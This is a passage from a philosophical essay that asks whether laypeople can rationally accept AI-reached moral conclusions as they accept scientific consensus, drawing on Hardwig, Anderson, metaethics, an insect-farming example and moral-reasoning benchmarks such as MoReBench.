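# Accepting moral conclusions from AI the way laypeople accept scientific consensus

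## Why it is rational to believe science one cannot check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the evidence, and few of them could assess it if they did. They take scientists' word for it. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when a person believes something because she has good reason to think that others have good reasons for it, without having those reasons herself. A layperson on a question is someone without the training to assess the evidence. Since nobody has training in everything, an expert in one field is a layperson in most others. Laypeople mostly rely on scientific consensus, which is the agreement of the great majority of qualified and diverse researchers in a field after open criticism.

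Some writers on the future of AI expect a similar relation to arise between people and AI systems on moral questions. AI systems might reason about ethics at a scale and speed that no human could match. An AI moral conclusion is a claim about what is right, wrong or valuable that AI systems reach through reflection that humans did not carry out and may be unable to follow. Suppose the systems report that the suffering of wild animals matters far more than almost anyone now thinks. A person who hears this could ignore it, try to redo the reasoning, or believe it on roughly the same basis as she believes that smoking causes cancer. Whether she may believe it on that basis depends on what makes her belief about smoking rational.

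### Believing on someone else's reasons

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave an answer that philosophers of science still work from. He limits it to claims for which there is evidence, and he counts as evidence anything that helps establish the truth of a claim, including sound arguments as well as facts. Suppose person A has evidence for such a claim, *p*, and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get that evidence. B then has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig thinks this gives B good reasons to believe *p* too.

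B's reasons for believing *p* are odd because they are evidence that A knows what he is talking about, not evidence for *p*. The case for *p* is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. If another expert, C, has evidence against *p*, A's evidence counts against C's, but B's belief adds nothing to A's side, and neither would the belief of a million laypeople who took A's word. A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, distinguishes first-order reasons, which are the evidence and its analysis, from second-order reasons, which are whatever else supports believing the speaker. A layperson who judges whom to believe by looking at expertise, honesty and accountability is making a second-order assessment.

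B's inability to check can go a long way down. Hardwig lists four ways in which B may fall short:

1. B has not carried out the inquiry that would provide the evidence for *p*.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps could never become competent.
3. B cannot assess the merits of the evidence that A's inquiry produced.
4. B may not even understand that evidence, or how it supports *p*.

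Hardwig offers himself as an example. He could follow a study of how mass media affect voters but could not say whether it was a good one. He could not read the papers on relativity, and after a losing struggle with first-year calculus he doubted that any amount of effort would change that. He holds that B can be rational in believing *p* even when all four apply. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on each person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, then the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. Hardwig finds this absurd enough to give up the requirement.

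Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, thinks that part of this needed less defence than Hardwig later gave it. Stated in terms of knowledge, the principle is that if B knows that A knows *p*, then B knows *p*. This follows from two widely accepted assumptions, without any appeal to trust. The first is that nobody can know a falsehood, so "A knows *p*" implies *p*. The second is that people know what follows from things they know, so if B also knows about this implication, B knows *p*.

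For Kappel, the harder case is the common one in which B simply trusts A, without sufficient evidence that A did the work properly or any evidence that he did not. Kappel proposes treating trust as a disposition to believe what a source reports. Such a disposition can yield knowledge if it is discriminating and responds to signs that something is wrong. This is a more realistic picture of how people believe science, since hardly anyone checks the track records of epidemiologists. It also makes the AI case look harder. Patients' deaths and bridge collapses have led people to correct some of their trust in doctors and engineers, but it is not obvious what would correct a habit of trusting AI systems about morals.

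### When thinking for oneself makes beliefs worse

Hardwig argues that people would have worse beliefs if they always tried to reduce their dependence on experts by reading up on a subject and then judging the experts' claims. Someone who accepts the argument so far may still feel that she ought to try, and Hardwig connects this feeling with Kant, who put thinking for oneself among his maxims for avoiding error. She could escape dependence on some experts, perhaps even on any given expert, but not on all of them at once. If she tried, she would end up with crude and untested opinions on every subject except the few she had time for. A patient with a heart complaint should not diagnose herself, even after reading a little cardiology.

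Checking up on the cardiologist does not end her dependence on experts. She can sensibly ask other doctors about him, but then she relies on them to know whether his reasons are good. She can also raise objections, but judging them takes his training, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. Most people can live with that in cardiology, but it is much less comfortable when the objection is that some course of action is cruel.

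Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more for her than for the expert's peers, who can test his arguments whatever his motives. When even the best experts disagree, she should suspend belief if she can. She cannot rationally defer if she has no way to find out who the experts are. All of these problems could easily arise with AI systems. A developer might profit from one answer, systems might give different answers, and the public might be unable to tell which of them reasons well.

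Hardwig also distinguishes the layperson's position from a dialogue among equals, in which neither side has the last word, and he refers readers to his earlier article on moral reasoning for that kind of dialogue. So he seems to have presumed that people meet as equals in moral discussion, at least in competence. An AI system that reasoned about ethics much better than any human would make that presumption harder to defend. The comparison with science therefore applies Hardwig's argument to a subject where he started from a different assumption.

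### The charm experiment

Scientists are often in the layperson's position, even inside their own projects. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to measure how often it produced charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that the team put about 50 person-years into equipment and improvements to the accelerator, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided up the analysis, examining about 2.5 million pictures and measuring 300,000 interesting events. They found 47 charm events, 37 of which met the team's final criteria. One group, which handled about a third of the data, spent about 60 person-years on it.

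No single person could have done this, and according to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have either. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own paper. A few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the others debated and corrected it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and maintained the equipment. Anyone who tried to repeat all the work alone would have wasted the effort, because Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years.

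Hardwig reduces the structure to a short chain:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that if both are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

Nobody here has all the evidence for *p*. Unless we are willing to say that most of modern science falls short of knowledge, Hardwig sees two options. Either D and E know *p* vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding *p*, or the community knows *p* and no individual does. He finds the second slightly easier to accept. Either way, for each piece of evidence, there is a person who has it and could in principle explain it to a suitably trained colleague. There might be no such person when an AI reaches a moral conclusion that people cannot follow.

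The charm team is a small example of the division of cognitive labour, in which many people using different methods share the work of inquiry, so the community learns what no member could learn or check alone. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has modelled how a community benefits from this division. It also leaves a lot of work unchecked because, as Rolin notes, replication takes time and money and scientists get more credit for novelty.

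### Moral reflection without the humans

The proposal to get moral conclusions from AI grew out of an older idea that people would do the thinking themselves. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early statements of that idea by the philosopher William MacAskill. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill noted that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet defended slavery. He argued that people today have probably made mistakes just as serious, and that spreading them across the galaxy would be a disaster. He therefore proposed that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and then wait, while perhaps ten billion people debated what is of value for ten thousand years. He called this the long reflection. Ten thousand years is short compared with a future of billions, like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. The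 philosopher Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

In another interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill suggested that AI systems could do moral philosophy, offer arguments and even devise new moral experiences for people to learn from. Humans would keep making the judgments of right and wrong, or hand them over to machines gradually, maybe over a very long time. He said that telling a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

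Since then, the proposed timetable has shrunk and the machines' share of the work has grown. Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, reports private discussions in which people took seriously the idea of a reflection lasting only weeks, with large numbers of very fast AI systems doing most of the intellectual work. *For A Deep Reflection*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, suggests that AI could make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. Both are guesses about systems that do not yet exist. However, Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, holds that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". If he is right, people could receive moral conclusions long before they had become the sort of people who might have reached them.

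Under the older plan, people living after ten thousand years of debate would have inherited the arguments along with the answer. If AI systems finish the reflection in weeks, people receive an answer they did not deliberate about. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026) in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, doubts that they would believe it, because people rarely take expert testimony seriously on non-empirical matters. He wants such AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions. Anyone who would rather keep those decisions with people has to explain why people should believe what the systems tell them, and the comparison with science is one way to do so.

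### The argument from analogy

Written out in premises, with the step that tests each of them, the argument runs as follows.

1. A layperson can rationally believe a scientific claim that she cannot check, if she has good reasons to believe that scientists have good reasons for it. This is Hardwig's conclusion, and the later steps take it as given.
2. Sustained inquiry is effective at finding the truth about moral questions, as it is in the sciences. Separating the factual parts of a conclusion from the moral parts shows how much of the conclusion needs this premise.
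3. A layperson can tell that an AI system is competent and honest without following its reasoning. The test is judging whether the source can be trusted, for which Elizabeth Anderson's criteria for assessing scientists offer a model.
4. Something other than moral judgments of the same kind shows that the system is reliable about morals. Looking for a check that does not rely on the source tests this, and the result bears on premise 2 as well.
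5. Agreement among AI systems is evidence in the way that agreement among scientists is. Judging whether agreement is evidence tests this.
6. A source that is reliable on a moral question may settle it for other people. The test is deciding whether a reliable source may settle a moral question, and the case for handing decisions to AI belongs there.
7. People accept the conclusion because they have these reasons, and not because the system is good at persuading them. Checking how acceptance comes about tests this.

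Therefore a layperson can rationally accept an AI moral conclusion that she cannot check. Deciding how far to accept it is a separate step, which covers how firmly she should believe it and what she may do based on it.

Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained and systematic inquiry, which outsiders can often recognize. He does not define an expert as someone whose views are true, because one would then have to know the truth to find the expert. He therefore needs a second premise to link expertise to truth. In a footnote, he says that an expert's views are less likely to be mistaken whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary for settling the question and "efficacious" in settling it. Astrologers do not meet the second condition, even after decades of inquiry. Readers could easily miss this premise because it hardly needs stating for science.

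Moral philosophy has fewer outward signs that its inquiry works than particle physics, where, for example, Bugg was confident that a better measurement was three years away. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that philosophers who have spent their careers on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of welfare, still disagree about its basic questions. They may disagree only because the questions are too hard for humans, which is the reason for bringing in AI. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and said that a failure to converge would make him more doubtful that there is any fact to find.

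One can avoid relying on moral facts by saying that moral inquiry aims at what people would value after careful reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* takes this approach and compares ethics to beauty, which a person can think about well or badly even if it is not objective. But this approach requires that there be something definite people would value. Lukas Gloor, commenting on Aldred's list, argues that there may not be, because very small changes to the procedure could lead even ideal reflection to different endpoints. In that case, two AI systems could both reflect faultlessly and report different conclusions, and a layperson would have no reason to believe one over the other.

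The premise is easiest to accept when a moral conclusion rests on facts, as many do. Hardwig says he believes, without having the evidence himself, that smoking causes lung cancer and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but what failure rate is acceptable is a different sort of question, and Hardwig does not separate the two.

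## Separating the factual parts of a conclusion from the moral parts

Just as a reactor's failure rate is one question and the acceptable rate another, most moral conclusions mix claims about how things are with claims about what matters. Only the second kind needs the premise that sustained inquiry finds the truth about morals, so a layperson should first find out how much of a conclusion is of that kind. Take an invented example. A large group of AI systems deliberates for some weeks about how people treat animals, and reports that farming insects on a large scale is seriously wrong. The layperson cannot follow the deliberation, but she can ask what the conclusion depends on. She gets five claims:

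1. Farmed insects are sentient, meaning that they can feel, and farms make them suffer.
2. Farms raise and kill insects in enormous numbers.
3. The conclusion follows logically from the other claims.
4. Equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species of the animal that feels it.
5. Small harms to a great many animals can add up to a serious wrong.

A complete argument would also have to weigh what people gain from insect farming, but these five are enough to work with.

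### The facts and the logic

Most of the money in insect farming has gone into black soldier fly larvae and mealworms. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* gives a median estimate of 1.9 trillion for the combined 2025 harvest, with about 142 billion alive at any one time. These figures imply that a larva spends roughly four weeks on a farm. The estimate comes from a model, not a count. The model starts with the money investors had put into the industry by June 2024 and projects it forward. It deducts a share for companies that fail, allows two to seven years for the rest to become working farms, and uses a cost of $2,700 to $19,000 for each tonne of yearly dried-insect capacity. Over many runs with different values, 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.37 and 7.1 trillion. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, also gives 1.9 trillion, but this supports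 the estimate only if the number did not come from the same model.

A layperson can treat this number like any other scientific estimate. If the AI systems were wrong by a factor of a hundred, someone with no interest in ethics could show the error by visiting the farms.

It is much harder to find out whether larvae suffer. Faunalytics' *Insect Farming* summarises a study arguing that people know too little about what farmed insects need. Researchers would also have to agree on what sort of nervous system or behaviour is enough for suffering, which is partly a philosophical problem and may have no experimental answer. Whether larvae suffer is still a question about what they feel, not about what anyone owes them. Accepting an AI system's answer would take the kind of trust people place in scientists, though with much less to support it.

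The logical step is closer to mathematics. Testing whether the conclusion follows requires no view about insects, so logicians or proof-checking software can do it. Hardwig's argument already covers this step, since he counts sound arguments as evidence. But a valid argument still leaves a choice. Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on the treatment of animals, concedes this about his own arguments. In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015), he observes that people refuse to give extra weight to members of their own race or sex, yet do so for members of their own species. Someone who sees the conflict can stop favouring her species or, "unpalatable as it may be", decide that racism and sexism are not wrong. In the same way, if AI systems show a person that her beliefs commit her to the conclusion about insects, she can accept the conclusion or drop one of the beliefs.

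People already rely on others for the non-moral parts of moral questions. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira, 2015) describes a man who wants to give to whichever charity saves the most lives per dollar and asks a friend in the non-profit sector which one that is. It does not seem odd for him to do this, or to ask a colleague to suggest a grade for a disruptive student because he does not trust himself to be fair. It would seem odd for him to believe that eating meat is permissible only because his friend said so. That would be moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief because a source holds it, without seeing for oneself why it is true.

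### How much depends on the moral claims

Suppose a farmed larva suffers a millionth as much in its life as a factory-farmed pig. If equal suffering counts equally and small harms add up, the suffering of a year's harvest of 1.9 trillion larvae matters as much as that of 1.9 million pigs (370,000 to 7.1 million across the model's range). Someone who thinks an insect's suffering counts for a thousandth of the same suffering in a pig, simply because it is an insect, would put the figure at 1,900 pigs. Someone who thinks tiny harms to separate animals never add up would see no serious wrong, and a more accurate count would not change her mind.

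Facts can still defeat the conclusion. If larvae feel nothing, the moral claims do not apply because there is no suffering to weigh. But no discovery about larvae could establish by itself that farming them is wrong. Two people can agree about what larvae feel, how many there are and which inferences are valid, and still disagree about the conclusion. Their disagreement is then about the moral part, where the comparison with science is least secure.

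### What a moral expert would know

We can't say what it would take to be an expert on whether small harms add up without a view about what moral judgments are. This is the subject of metaethics, and its main positions change the comparison with scientific consensus in different ways.

*Essays on Moral Realism* (Hyun 2017) defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments are beliefs that represent the world, that some of them are true, and that their truth does not depend on the attitudes of any actual or idealised person. Being square is objective in this sense, unlike being funny. If realism is true, a moral expert is unusually good at finding facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, much as a geographer finds out where a town is. The comparison with science then needs no adjustment, but the premise that moral inquiry leads to the truth becomes very demanding, because people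 or machines could reflect for centuries and end up with a perfectly consistent set of false beliefs.

Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, admits that reasoning might only make beliefs more consistent without correcting wrong starting points. He still puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AI that answers important moral questions correctly. One reason he gives is that evolution never selected humans for philosophy, yet they know many things they cannot verify, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with a false look of age. He thinks developers could plausibly copy whatever makes this possible. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone agrees that the universe is more than five minutes old, whereas thoughtful people disagree about whether tiny harms add up.

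McGrath (2011) also raises a puzzle for realism in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*. If there are moral facts that are hard to find, some people should be better than others at finding them, and taking their word should seem as normal as taking a geographer's word that Tartu is in Estonia. Yet deferring to someone on a moral question seems odd. Davia and Palmira reply that the puzzle depends on cases in which the two people are stipulated to know the same facts, grasp the same concepts and think equally well. That makes them epistemic peers, meaning equals in evidence and in the ability to assess it, and in any subject it is irrational to discard one's own judgment entirely in favour of a peer's. Davia and Palmira allow that there may be moral experts, but say that the puzzle cases contain none.

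If deferring to someone on a moral question seems odd because that person is usually our peer, it should not seem odd to defer to an AI system that really does reason better and with less bias than a layperson. Many people would probably still find it odd, which would count against this explanation. Such a system would also fall outside the dialogue among "presumed epistemic equals" that Hardwig had in mind for moral reasoning.

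Other views hold that a moral claim is true if people would endorse it after ideal reflection, with full information, no bias and all the time they needed. A moral expert would then be an expert about people, like a doctor who can tell what a patient would choose if she understood the treatment. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would make the work easier for AI, because we can verify what people would care about under given conditions. But nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, so we could at most test predictions about slightly better conditions than usual, such as what a thousand people would think about insect farming after a month of study. Such predictions can still be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike most claims about attitude-independent moral facts.

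These views also raise the question of whose reflection counts. Constructivists, whom Davia and Palmira discuss, hold that moral truth comes from people's practical commitments. Some constructivists think it varies from person to person. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, so moral truth is the same for everyone. If she is right, the conclusion about insects is true or false for everyone, as it would be under realism. If moral truth varies, "insect farming is wrong" is incomplete until someone adds for whom, and the layperson should want to know whether the systems' conclusion is meant to cover people like her.

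Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgments resemble desires and are not beliefs about the world. On A. J. Ayer's view, calling insect farming wrong expresses a feeling about it and is neither true nor false, so an expert could not be right about it. Bertrand Russell held a similar view. According to Singer's lecture, Russell thought that whether capital punishment serves the greatest happiness is a scientific question, but that getting readers to adopt a goal is closer to preaching. AI systems could then be experts on the conditional claim that insect farming is wrong if equal suffering counts equally and small harms add up. A listener who came to accept the "if" part would have changed what she cares about rather than learned a fact.

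Later non-cognitivists, such as Simon Blackburn, do call moral judgments true, because they think that calling a claim true is just a way of making it. But deference is still difficult, argues Guy Fletcher, whose argument Hyun examines, because people can hardly form feelings such as anger or guilt on someone else's word. A person who hears from a reliable source that mealworm farms deserve her outrage may have no objection and still feel nothing. If the moral judgment is the feeling itself, she has not yet accepted the conclusion. Hyun replies that it should then seem just as strange for a four-year-old to defer to her father when he tells her that stealing is wrong, but it does not. Other non-cognitivists identify moral judgments with accepting norms or plans, and a person could perhaps adopt a plan on good advice.

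### Whether there are moral experts

Ayer thought it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as the champion of virtue, and C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers have no special information about right and wrong. In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) disagrees with both. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has to gather facts about how animals suffer and how farms treat them, select the relevant ones, combine them with a basic moral position, and guard against the bias that comes from wanting to eat meat. Singer argues that a person who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, will reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone without these advantages.

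Gilbert Ryle had a different objection. He thought that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, so people can stop caring about the difference but cannot forget it. He concluded that being honest does not make someone an expert at anything. Singer answers that caring is not enough when values conflict. For example, someone overpaid by a wealthy man could either tell him or give the money to famine relief.

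AI systems might do very well at most of the tasks on Singer's list. They could know more facts and arguments than any philosopher, and they would not be biased by an appetite for meat. But Singer has the thinker combine the evidence with whatever moral views she already holds. His argument therefore shows that an expert would be better at gathering evidence and combining it with those views, but not that the expert's views themselves would be better. In the insect case, the claims about equal weight and adding up are basic moral views of this kind.

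*Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (Lohmar 2021) offers an argument that could close this gap. People often put off hard moral decisions to read, think and talk, because they expect to judge better later. Lohmar imagines an average person deciding how much to give to charity, who already knows every relevant fact that philosophers know. She gets many more hours to think, then the philosophical literature, then colleagues who criticise her views. Lohmar finds it highly plausible that she ends up more reliable, and since her knowledge of charities has not changed, the improvement must lie in her moral judgment. AI systems could have far more time to think, literature to draw on and criticism of their views.

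To call such a person an expert, Lohmar also assumes that ordinary people do somewhat better than chance on moral questions, whereas most would be helpless with quantum physics. That seems right for promises and theft, but it is less obvious for minute harms to trillions of larvae, because people have never practised their moral judgment on anything similar. If their starting intuitions about such cases are worthless, spending more hours refining them may not help. Some philosophers reply that training itself improves intuitions. Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* that they often argue by analogy with physics, where nobody dismisses experts' judgments just because untrained people have poor intuitions. But outsiders can see that training in physics works, and the analogy provides no comparable evidence that training in ethics does.

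Maclean rejects the enterprise more broadly. In *The Elimination of Morality*, she denies that philosophers have moral expertise and argues that judgments about killing cannot rest on a prior theory of the value of life. If she is right, AI systems that derived a verdict on insects from a general theory of suffering would be wrong to start from that theory, however well they reasoned from it. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, gives philosophers the smaller job of helping people make more informed choices, while people go on disagreeing about how to weigh the theoretical costs and benefits. AI systems could do this job for insect farming by working out what else a person would have to believe if she denied that small harms add up. She could use their work without deferring to them on moral questions or having to identify a moral expert.

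### Values inside the factual claims

One might object that nobody can separate facts from values as the list of five claims suggests. Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) gives this objection some support. Anderson argues that laypeople can judge which scientists to trust about climate change, but also that value judgments can legitimately influence how scientists construct and assess theories, especially in applied science. She writes that scientists have "no special expertise on these value judgments" and that citizens may criticise a theory for leaving out certain values or including bad ones.

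Values enter the insect example early. The Rethink Priorities estimate leaves out breeding stock and larvae that die before harvest, which makes sense for measuring an industry's output, but someone worried about suffering would want to count them. Values also affect how much evidence of sentience a researcher requires. One who most fears overlooking real suffering will ask for less than one who most fears burdening a useful industry needlessly, so the two could reach different conclusions from the same experiments. Selecting the morally relevant facts, as Singer's list requires, also takes some idea of what matters.

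So the division is not clean, but it can still be useful, because people can often identify the hidden value judgments. The systems could give a probability that larvae suffer instead of a verdict on whether they are sentient, and could count deaths with and without the early ones. If the conclusion holds either way, the layperson need not worry about these choices. If it depends on one of them, she has found another moral claim to add to her list. Value judgments are harder to separate out when a word like "cruel" both describes and condemns what a farmer does, or when the deliberation is too long for her to search, since any step could contain one. In science, colleagues with different values have a fair chance of noticing such judgments.

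Anderson's remark poses a harder problem for the comparison than the mixing of facts and values does. She defends trusting scientists about the climate but denies that they have special expertise about values, while the AI proposal would have laypeople trust AI about values too. A defender can reply that climate scientists lack moral expertise because they study the climate, and that systems built to reflect on ethics would be in a different position. This reply is fair, since Anderson is writing about scientists and not about everyone who might study values. But she can recommend trusting climate scientists because anyone with a high school education and web access can look up their qualifications, their honesty and their record of answering critics. A defender of the AI proposal needs to find something laypeople could look up about an AI system before accepting its conclusion that small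 harms add up.

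## Judging whether the source can be trusted

People already know roughly how to look up a cardiologist or a climate scientist, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what they should look for. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should decide between two experts who contradict each other. Clark, in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?*, lists the five sources of evidence that he thinks she may have:

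1. the experts' arguments, and how well each expert copes with the other's
2. agreement from additional experts
3. appraisals by people in a position to judge experts, including the credentials such people have awarded
4. signs of interests or biases behind an expert's view
5. the experts' track records

An AI system would do very well if judged by its arguments, because it can fluently answer any objection within seconds. That is a reason to give arguments less weight. Clark worries that judging experts by debate favours smooth talkers, and experts with money to spend on communication, over people who speak with an accent or in a second language. How much agreement among experts means depends on how they came to agree, and it is hard to say what would count as a track record on moral questions. So credentials and interests are what a layperson could most easily look up today.

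### Anderson's three assessments

Anderson's layperson assesses a speaker's expertise, honesty, and epistemic responsibility. For expertise, she asks whether he has access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. For honesty, she asks whether he says what he believes without misleading people by leaving things out. For epistemic responsibility, she asks whether he answers the evidence and arguments that others bring against him. She can see whether he responds to experts' criticism even though she cannot tell whether he ran his experiment properly.

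Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in a distant applied field
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. scientists with a doctorate in another field and a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish research in the field
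7. scientists whose findings other experts in the field use in their own research
8. leaders of the field, whose theories or methods have become standard

A person's word carries more weight with each step up the scale, and the increase is steepest over the last three steps. For honesty and responsibility, Anderson gives warning signs instead of a scale: taking money from people with a stake in the answer, having faked data, repeatedly misrepresenting opponents, refusing to share methods, and going to the press before making the case to other experts.

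The sign of an untrustworthy source that takes the least research to spot is a failure to respond to objections. Anderson imagines an opponent of evolution who claims that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers by describing a line of fossils from a four-legged land animal to modern toothed whales, along which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The opponent then repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A layperson can see that he has not responded without knowing any palaeontology. If he had said instead that two of the animals were reptiles and so could not be ancestors of whales, he would have been wrong, but he would have addressed the evidence, and Anderson would not fault him for irrationality. Her test therefore identifies people who ignore objections, but not those who answer them badly.

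### The climate case

To find out whether ordinary people could make these judgments, Anderson tried making them about human-caused climate change. She used only the first few results of a simple web search and the pages they linked to, which in 2011 mostly meant Wikipedia. She found a 2004 survey of research papers, 75 per cent of which endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted. The other 25 per cent dealt with methods or ancient climates, and none rejected it. In a 2009 survey, 97 per cent of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. A 2010 study of researchers with at least 20 climate papers each put support at 97 to 98 per cent, and found that the unconvinced had published about half as many papers as the convinced. These figures are old, and scientists have become more certain since. The Intergovernmental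 Panel on Climate Change put the chance that humans had caused most of the warming at 90 per cent or more in 2007, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal.

The dissenters were just as easy to look up. A petition against the theory claimed 31,072 signers in 2008, but only 3,697 of them said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. About 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of these and found one active researcher and six people who said they would not sign again.

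The two sides also behaved differently when challenged. Critics attacked a 1998 reconstruction of past temperatures, and the US National Academy of Sciences investigated. It found errors but confirmed the substance of the work. One of the original researchers then corrected the errors and published new work with better data. Opponents ignored all of this and kept alleging fraud.

Anderson concludes that laypeople can easily make these judgments. Yet Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought human activity had caused global warming fell from 61 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2010. Part of her explanation comes from experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy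 expert, but only 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values did. When he called the risk low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. His credentials were the same in both cases, so people were judging him by whether they liked his conclusion. A moral conclusion from an AI would probably provoke this reaction more strongly, because it would be directly about people's values.

### Whether laypeople can really do this

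Clark doubts that most people have the time or the knowledge to apply such criteria. They can't tell that a scientist is misrepresenting her colleagues unless they know what the colleagues said, or that data are cherry-picked unless they have a fair idea of the rest. Outward signs can also mislead. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for research that looked like science and used it to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking.

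Judging whom to trust is even harder when respected institutions disagree. During the West African Ebola epidemic, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved vaccine trials that the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences considered unsafe. The Academy's members include eminent scientists, so people could not have decided which body to believe by ranking individuals by their qualifications. Many Ghanaians were also following the dispute on local radio rather than the web. Parliament suspended the trials, and they never took place.

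*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues, more radically, that laypeople should stop trying to settle disputes between experts, because doing so will not reliably give them better-justified beliefs. This conflicts with Anderson's view less than it seems to, because she tells laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts reach a consensus. Her climate case works because climate experts had reached one. Noticing that nearly all the qualified people agree is much easier than working out which of two is right.

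Scientists can also help laypeople judge whether to trust them by publishing their funding and qualifications, which journalists can check. A Reuters Institute paper on journalism (2026) includes Anderson's criteria in a chapter about trust. There is not yet a settled body of experts on machine moral reasoning whose consensus journalists could report, so laypeople have to start with the AI systems themselves.

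### What could replace a degree

On moral questions, Anderson's ranking would put an AI system that proves theorems or designs drugs near the bottom, with scientists whose doctorate is in another field, even though it may look like an expert on everything. A degree in the right field counts for more because people who know the field have tested the holder. The closest equivalent for an AI system is a published test of its moral reasoning.

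MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues released in 2025, tests how well AI models analyse moral dilemmas. Philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each of 1,000 dilemmas should cover. AI models then wrote analyses, and an automated judge checked them against the lists. The strongest models covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result makes the models look worse than they are. The models wrote essays, which have to follow one line of argument and leave things out, whereas the philosophers wrote checklists. So Zhu and Lazar gave models the philosophers' task for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists included 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, compared with 71 per cent for its essays on the same cases. GPT-5.4 went from 68 to 88 per cent. Eleven models also raised points that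 the philosophers had missed. Across 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the human side, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. Much of the models' surplus was advice about framing and practical wisdom. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points, 917 to 878.

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

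A layperson should not treat that 89 per cent as evidence of expertise. General criteria are easier to meet than specific ones, and AI models did both the rewriting and the judging. No philosophers wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows what a human would have scored. A bigger problem is that after the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a tiny model, scored 89.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. A test that barely separates these two will not help anyone decide which system to trust with a question that philosophers have failed to settle.

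Listing considerations is also the part of moral reasoning that the layperson least needs help with. Any competent checklist for insect farming would mention that tiny harms might add up, but she wants to know whether they do. Zhu and Lazar say that their results are about structured dilemmas and explicit analysis. They also cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in scenarios with little ambiguity.

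Peer recognition might be a better guide than tests. Anderson's seventh step depends on other experts using someone's findings, and philosophers could use an AI system's arguments in the same way. If they kept finding new arguments in its work that they could follow and wanted to build on, this would be some evidence that the rest of its work was good. This evidence would be indirect, because philosophers could vouch only for the parts they understood, and a layperson most needs reassurance about the other parts. It would also persuade only people who already think moral philosophers are experts on morals.

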